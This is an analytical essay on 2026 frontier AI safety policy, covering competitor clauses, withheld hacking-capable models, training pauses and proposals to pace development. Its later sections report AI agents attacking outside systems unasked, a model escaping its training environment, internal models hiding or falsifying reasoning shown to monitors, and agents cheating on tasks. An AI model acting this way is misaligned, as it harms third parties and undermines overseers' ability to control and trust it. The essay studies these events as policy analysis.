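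That delay makes Apollo's three days harder to explain. If OpenAI could wait weeks for better safeguards, it could presumably have waited another week for Apollo. The public documents don't establish why it didn't. The near-final version may have come late, or the new security rules may have made outside access difficult to arrange. OpenAI may also not have wanted to lose more time to Anthropic once the safeguards were ready.

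Automation partly explains why testing periods have shortened. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. On 1,000 such chips, that would take a little more than eight days. Astra needed only 12 hours to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system, so even a demanding test of its hacking ability could finish within a day. But people still have to invent new tests and decide whether a model behaved well only because the situation looked like a test. Developers could use the time saved by automation for that work instead of launching sooner.

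Some releases also get less testing because they are smaller updates. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to be a low-risk incremental improvement on models it had already examined, so a full investigation from scratch would have added little. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to Astra's system card. Update size doesn't explain the testing of Astra itself, which is the first model OpenAI has placed in its highest category of hacking risk. Minor updates can also cause problems, as when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that it had expected few people to notice.

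Staged release can also replace some testing before launch. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions restricted for longer. A first stage lasting days can expose faults that show up at once in ordinary use, but it is much less likely to reveal a rare failure or one that users enjoy. For example, the small group who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before everyone else had liked it.

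## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Safety frameworks are voluntary, so each developer decides whether to keep its promises when a competitor behaves worse. OpenAI has reserved the right to weaken its safeguards in that situation. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training models that it couldn't make safe, citing competition as one reason.

### OpenAI's clause

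OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer serious injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. These include abilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability at the "Critical" level.

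The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then require less of its own models in the same area, but only if it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

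The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But the clause doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI must be, or when it must restore the old safeguards. It also doesn't require an outsider to check the judgement about overall risk. A group of OpenAI's leaders assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, senior management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

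Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the advisory group judges whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders might not notice that a competitor's carelessness had changed the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published online, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the required level of assurance open. If so, OpenAI could accept more risk without invoking the clause.

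In a later document about complying with Californian and European rules, OpenAI describes the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptably low. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

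Anthropic's recommendation for all developers differs greatly from its own plan when AI could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. It recommends that every developer of such a model protect it against even well-funded attackers, which would probably require SL4, a demanding security standard from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections, such as filters on the model's answers, to more uses. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, SL4 had been among Anthropic's commitments. GovAI also notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard.

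Anthropic added a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify the risks. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and also blamed a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME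 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises could be trusted, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative. But Semafor reports that a member of Anthropic's board defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

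The main criticism of Anthropic is that it withdrew its promise to stop before stopping became expensive, which is when such a promise matters most. Its defenders can fairly point out that no existing safeguard became weaker, but that doesn't answer this criticism. Still, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to withdraw it openly than to let governments rely on it.

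### Anthropic's commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's new policy allows for what the company calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the new policy has no clause that lets the company lower a particular safeguard.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic partly relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |
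| What the company may do | Require weaker safeguards in that area | Continue development or release |
| What it must show | Overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and its safeguards remain better than the rival's | How its models and precautions compare with rivals', and any benefits of continuing |
| What it must disclose | The change, and information supporting the comparison | The analysis, and its efforts to alert the public and seek regulation, with possible redactions |
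| Who decides | Management, with oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and a separate trust if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's rule is stricter about the result because OpenAI has to show that overall risk stays the same and that its precautions are better than a rival's, while Anthropic doesn't have to show either. However, Anthropic has stricter approval requirements. The trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

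An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them require delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is doubling the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
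- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where one competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is careful. Anthropic will probably face this situation. Its best public model and OpenAI's were roughly level in November, so it could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was close.

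This gap became more important on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that the company based the decision on what it expects from future models. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed the threshold, but calls that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

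Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February without restoring the old promise. In April it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks it should, which it says was always the case. Later that month it gave the trust its power to request outside reviews, and in May it revised its threshold for new biological weapons. The July version narrowed the research threshold. Anthropic won't count it as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. That version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company plans a framework on the pace of development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

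### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C each sell a model that can help with serious cyberattacks. Criminals try to get this help from each model 100 times a month, and each developer blocks 99 percent of the attempts, so one attempt a month succeeds on each model, or three in total.

C then releases a new model that blocks only 90 percent, perhaps because customers disliked its filters. If every developer may match the least careful one, A and B can also drop to 90 percent. The resulting harm depends on whether criminals move to the weakest model.

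| Successful attempts a month | No criminals move | Half of A's and B's move to C | All move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three block 99% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C blocks 90%, A and B hold at 99% | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| All three block 90% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If no criminals switch to C's model, C's release adds nine successful attempts and A and B add 18 by matching it, so they do twice as much damage as C. If all of them switch, C's release has already done all the damage, and A and B protect nobody by keeping their stronger safeguards. The process can also repeat, and nothing in a policy that only permits matching raises the minimum level of protection. If C next releases a model that blocks 80 percent of attempts, A and B may match it again, and successful attempts rise to 60.

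OpenAI's conditions would change this, though some would help only a little. If A and B must stay more protective than C, they can't lower the floor below 90 percent, but they could still drop to 91. If no criminals switched providers, 28 attempts would then succeed, only two fewer than under full matching.

The test of overall risk is much stronger. If no criminals move, A's drop from 99 to 91 percent would raise the total from 12 to 20. A could not honestly call that harmless, so it would have to keep its safeguards, and so would B. The chain would stop with C. But a drop from 99 to 98 percent would raise the total only from 12 to 13. A might decide that this increase wasn't meaningful, and then make the same decision the following month.

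A cut in safeguards that passes the test can still become dangerous later. Suppose all the criminals have moved to C, so A and B drop to 91 percent without adding to the harm. If C then repairs its model and returns to 99 percent, the criminals can go back to A and B, where 27 attempts a month will succeed. A deadline or a duty to restore the safeguards would require A and B to return to 99 percent too.

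Public notice lets outsiders check A's arithmetic before others copy it, and it may embarrass C into improving. The duty to confirm C's conduct guards against mistaken beliefs about rivals, since developers can't easily see one another's safeguards. Without it, A and B could each wrongly believe the other had become careless and weaken their own safeguards, even if no one had made a careless release. These conditions bind only the developers that adopt them, so A's restraint would not stop B from matching C.

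### The case for such clauses and the case against

The case for a competitor clause is strongest when a rival has released an equally dangerous open-weight model. Criminals can run that model without safeguards, so a closed developer that keeps strict filters turns away legitimate customers while stopping few determined criminals. Such a model is most likely to exist for abilities that are no longer new, because open-weight models take about half a year to catch up in cybersecurity.

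The argument is much weaker for accidents. If A might lose control of its model, C's equally dangerous model doesn't make A's any safer. Each model adds its own chance of disaster, so A's precautions still reduce the total risk. Even in Gan's model, where one catastrophe ruins everybody, a single developer's restraint achieves about 27 percent of what a common limit would. OpenAI's clause makes no exception for this kind of danger, although its test of overall risk should rule out most cuts to precautions against accidents.

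Clauses of this kind can also change what rivals do in the first place. If C releases a poorly protected model and the others hold firm, it faces angry regulators and customers alone. A's clause weakens C's reason to be careful, because C can expect others to follow and share the blame. But C might want to release the less protected model to win customers who dislike filters, and it would lose that advantage once A and B matched it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of such a response can discourage the first breach. This works only if C cares more about keeping its lead than about sharing the blame.

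These policies also create a conflict of interest, because the company that would gain sales from weaker safeguards decides whether a rival has been careless and whether the overall risk would rise. Even if nobody acts in bad faith, the company will tend to find the evidence for weakening them persuasive. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust, which helps somewhat, but both belong to the same company. An outside evaluator with access to both developers' models could make the comparison more credible.

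The opposite strategy is to set a standard and make rivals follow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that recruitment can do this. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is the recollection of an executive with a stake in the claim, and it doesn't establish that the companies adopted the practices. It also suggests a drawback of the February revision, which is that a promise that depends on competitors gives candidates less to admire.

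### Whether any developer has used one

By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that any developer had invoked such a clause. If OpenAI invoked its clause, it would have to say so publicly. In its July policy, Anthropic still described the situation it feared as one that had not arisen. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks Anthropic's July models posed through automated research were low, so the company had little need to justify those risks by pointing to competitors.

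Anthropic has since held models back when no promise tied to rivals' actions clearly required it to. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying its latest one by six weeks, because its filters against misuse weren't good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Competitors may have had influence even without a formal invocation. OpenAI can consider rivals' models whenever it judges its own safeguards, and Anthropic can set goals that it expects to meet without falling behind. Neither would have to announce that it had relaxed anything.

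## Models held back or weakened for safety

Three developers held back or weakened models for safety in 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, without material about cyberattacks. None visibly lost ground to rivals afterwards. But each was selling one of the best models of its kind, so their success is weak evidence about whether customers value caution.

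### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April as its most capable model yet, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor's blog, quotes the company as saying it didn't plan to release this model generally but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class safely.

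Anthropic limited access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model cost them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, says an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to the model through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement.

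On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many competitors would have similar models within six to twelve months. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to offer such abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is reserved for approved users.

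The two announcements can be reconciled. To offer the public Mythos-level hacking ability, Anthropic would have to tell defenders from attackers. Fable 5 avoids that problem by using a filter to pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The filter still has to recognise those requests, and Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that it would also catch some legitimate work at first. Anthropic can hardly have built and tested such a filter in a week, so the company must have been nearly ready to launch when it published the June statement.

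During the two months when the public couldn't buy a Mythos-class model, OpenAI restricted some of its own hacking models too. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber for defenders in mid-April, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). Hart reports in *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only* that the later GPT-5.5-Cyber also went first to selected defenders. Among models on general sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index until Fable 5 overtook it by a point in June.

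Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144 percent in the second quarter, and in May the company overtook OpenAI in the number of Ramp customers paying for its products. It might have grown faster with Mythos Preview on sale, although a shortage of computing power could have limited the gain.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw. Anthropic's publicity emphasised finding flaws, with partners reporting more than 10,000 serious ones by June. The evidence is therefore stronger for the danger that justified the restriction than for the advertised advantage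 for defenders.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

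By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that had only recently become public. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. It also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

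The several halts that news reports described in August and September were part of two episodes. The first three rows below describe parts of the first episode, which began in July and became public in August. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | After the July break-in at Hugging Face | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
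| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | From 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Gradually, as each task met the rules |
| Training of its latest models | From about 25 September | A model's escape on 20 September | No date given at the time |

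Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also counts the September halt as the second in three months. It came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the halt to a different incident, in which an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the environment's network filtering.

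OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to the first episode's "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Suppose a developer has $100 million in sales and spends $60 million on computing power to serve them. Monitoring all of that work at the same rate would cost another $12 million, reducing what the developer has left from $40 million to $28 million. When customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors it only during tool use, and it hasn't published how much computing power that monitoring takes.

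OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to resist people who try to trick it into helping with attacks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

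OpenAI warned ordinary customers that the monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue. In a program that calls the model directly, the task stops, which is a serious nuisance for a business that has left an agent running overnight.

A delay of several weeks should have cost OpenAI revenue too, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that a four-week delay costs a frontier model 18 to 24 percent of its lifetime revenue. OpenAI has not published what it lost, but Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index after its release. Mowshowitz lists Astra's strength among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, although Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of that quarter. The September pause didn't put OpenAI behind for long either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level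 with Anthropic's best public model by 17 November. However, OpenAI may have done much of the training for GPT-6.2 Astra before the pause.

OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, wasn't free to exploit the summer delay. In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules. But by 2 September, Anthropic had disclosed its own temporary pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

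### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it planned to publish the model's weights. Other people would then run the model, so Moonshot couldn't rely on filters or monitoring. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

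The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The change looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of the test. Even with the filtering, criminals could soon download a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Filtering the training data has the advantage that every copy of the model lacks the removed knowledge. But a skilled user can try to add it back with further training, much as Cursor retrained an earlier Kimi model for coding.

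Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it led all open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The filtering evidently didn't ruin the model for other work. Few customers need a model that can attack networks, so Moonshot probably lost little business except from security firms, which use such skills to test their clients' defences. Removing abilities that many paying customers want, such as advanced biology, would be a harder decision.

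### Whether buyers reward care

A Fortune profile of Dario Amodei has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", but Nolan reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. The company expects that the dispute over its refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to demand extra protections in their contracts.

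Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that customers have left. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began in February. It may have lost government contracts and cautious contractors, but any loss was small compared with the growth in its other business.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. Anthropic's new shareholders couldn't easily stop such sacrifices. According to Anthropic, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, and the separate trust elects most of the board. Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

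The best evidence that a particular precaution put customers off concerns data retention. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. VKTR expected this to matter to companies in regulated industries, where vendors' access to data is already sensitive. Mowshowitz lists Fable's retention rule among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter and notes that the prospectus discusses the problem. A hospital or bank may reasonably prefer a less cautious supplier that deletes its customers' data sooner.

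The retention rule may also partly explain why Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic a month after launch. But the model also cost twice as much as Opus, and its filters sent some legitimate requests elsewhere. In addition, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Notices on Anthropic's launch page record the suspension and the models' later return. The available sales figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

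Gray Swan, a security start-up, has published figures that would help customers choose a more trustworthy model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

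Menlo Ventures estimates that the two developers with the lowest cheating rates receive 86 percent of enterprise API spending. This is consistent with buyers rewarding good behaviour, although they can't have been responding to the rates themselves, which weren't published until December. They may have noticed models cheating when they used them, or chosen these developers' models for their ability, since a model that can do a task properly has less need to cheat. The developer's identity doesn't seem to be the main factor, because one of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as another.

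Cheating also harms the customer directly, so competition should help reduce it, just as competition kept supermarket shelves stocked. Gray Swan's cheating rates don't cover misuse that harms people other than the customer, and customers have less reason to punish providers for that.

### Whether caution spreads to rivals

At first sight, the events of 2026 look like a race to the top on safety. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered its own hacking models to selected defenders first. Anthropic also disclosed a training pause two weeks after OpenAI disclosed one.

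However, some of these steps came too close together to be imitation. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber within about two weeks of Mythos Preview and can hardly have conceived, trained and tested it in that time. Both companies were probably responding to their models' growing ability to hack. The summer pauses also followed similar accidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's broke into three companies.

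Government pressure is another possible reason that several developers adopted similar safety policies. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on Anthropic's safety mission and business, argues that these similarities don't prove the company led the others, because they all faced pressure from regulators. OpenAI told the White House in August about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Condon notes that lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. Moonshot released its filtered model a month later, though there is no public evidence that the agreement influenced it.

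Developers may also become more careful because accidents threaten their business. Semafor makes this argument about OpenAI's summer pause, under the slogan "Safety is the product". A company will struggle to sell agents if its agents escape and attack strangers. This incentive doesn't depend on rivals setting an example, but it applies mainly to failures that become public.

The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if it showed a developer adopting an expensive precaution after losing customers or recruits to a more careful rival. Amodei's account of what job candidates tell other companies comes closest, but it doesn't show that those companies made any expensive changes.

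### Other reasons to hold a model back

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so they had good reason to impress investors. Even a single safeguard can serve both safety and commercial interests. Fable 5's filter diverts requests about weapons and hacking, but it also diverts attempts to copy the model through distillation, and diverting those attempts protects Anthropic's sales. Still, Epoch AI's review indicates that the jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was real, so it is hard to dismiss the restriction on the model as pure marketing.

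Scarce computing power may partly explain the same restriction. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 later did, which suggests it may have been expensive to run. Even Fable 5 was included in some subscriptions only until 22 June unless capacity allowed an extension, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*. Anthropic later rented $5 billion of extra computing power at short notice. But a company merely short of chips would have done better to sell access to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead offered enough credits to buy 800 billion output tokens at the list price, and chose the recipients for their role in maintaining important software.

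The most serious objection is that a developer can keep a dangerous model from customers but continue to use it internally. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about it (Parekh, 2026). The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain fully in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or feared that executives would put profit first.

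Two dozen unnamed sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but the companies didn't dispute the basic problem in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in training. It also acknowledged that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

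An unreleased model can still be very useful to its developer. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Parekh calculates that a single research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, about ten times what the most generous $200 subscription provides in that time. Such models can also help build their successors, which matters more for the race between developers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

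A developer that withholds a finished model therefore loses sales but does not necessarily fall behind its competitors. A developer that pauses training also loses some research, so OpenAI's summer halt was a greater competitive sacrifice than a restricted release of the same length would have been.

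## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

If only one developer stops training, its rivals have time to pass it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers slow down together, and leaders at three rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. By early December Anthropic had postponed a training run, and OpenAI had published data the industry could use to set a common limit. But the release dates of new models show no clear slowdown.

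### What led to the September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down partly because AI had advanced much faster since about the summer. Amodei attributed this mainly to AI models doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, researchers have less and less time to study one before a stronger one replaces it.

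The other reason was an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

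More evidence for the speed-up came in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for automated research in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

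The cause of Anthropic's speedup is still in dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have had the same cause as OpenAI's. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up AI research, progress should keep accelerating.

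### The three steps

An open letter had already called for an international effort to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. AI Futures Project takes the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI above a given capability level. Amodei uses it more loosely, to mean that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so.

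Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He thinks that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the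 extent that compliance can be verified.

A company can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second requires competitors to coordinate, which is legally difficult without government support, and the third is up to governments. Embedded evaluators could let rivals trust a promise to slow down, though they don't slow development themselves. This matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to pace development can fail if a breach stays hidden for too long.

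### Endorsements within nine hours

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that frontier development needed pacing. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

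None of these messages committed a company to anything, and the three men hadn't agreed on what "slow" meant. They also had a political reason to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some lawmakers wanted to act against AI immediately, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Altman made a more concrete concession that weekend when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

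### How the lead over China limits a slowdown

In the September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

Suppose American developers working at full speed would reach some dangerous capability in *T* months, and Chinese developers would reach it *L* months later. If the Americans work at a fraction *s* of full speed, they need *T* ÷ *s* months. They stay ahead only if

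*T* ÷ *s* < *T* + *L*, so *s* > *T* ÷ (*T* + *L*)

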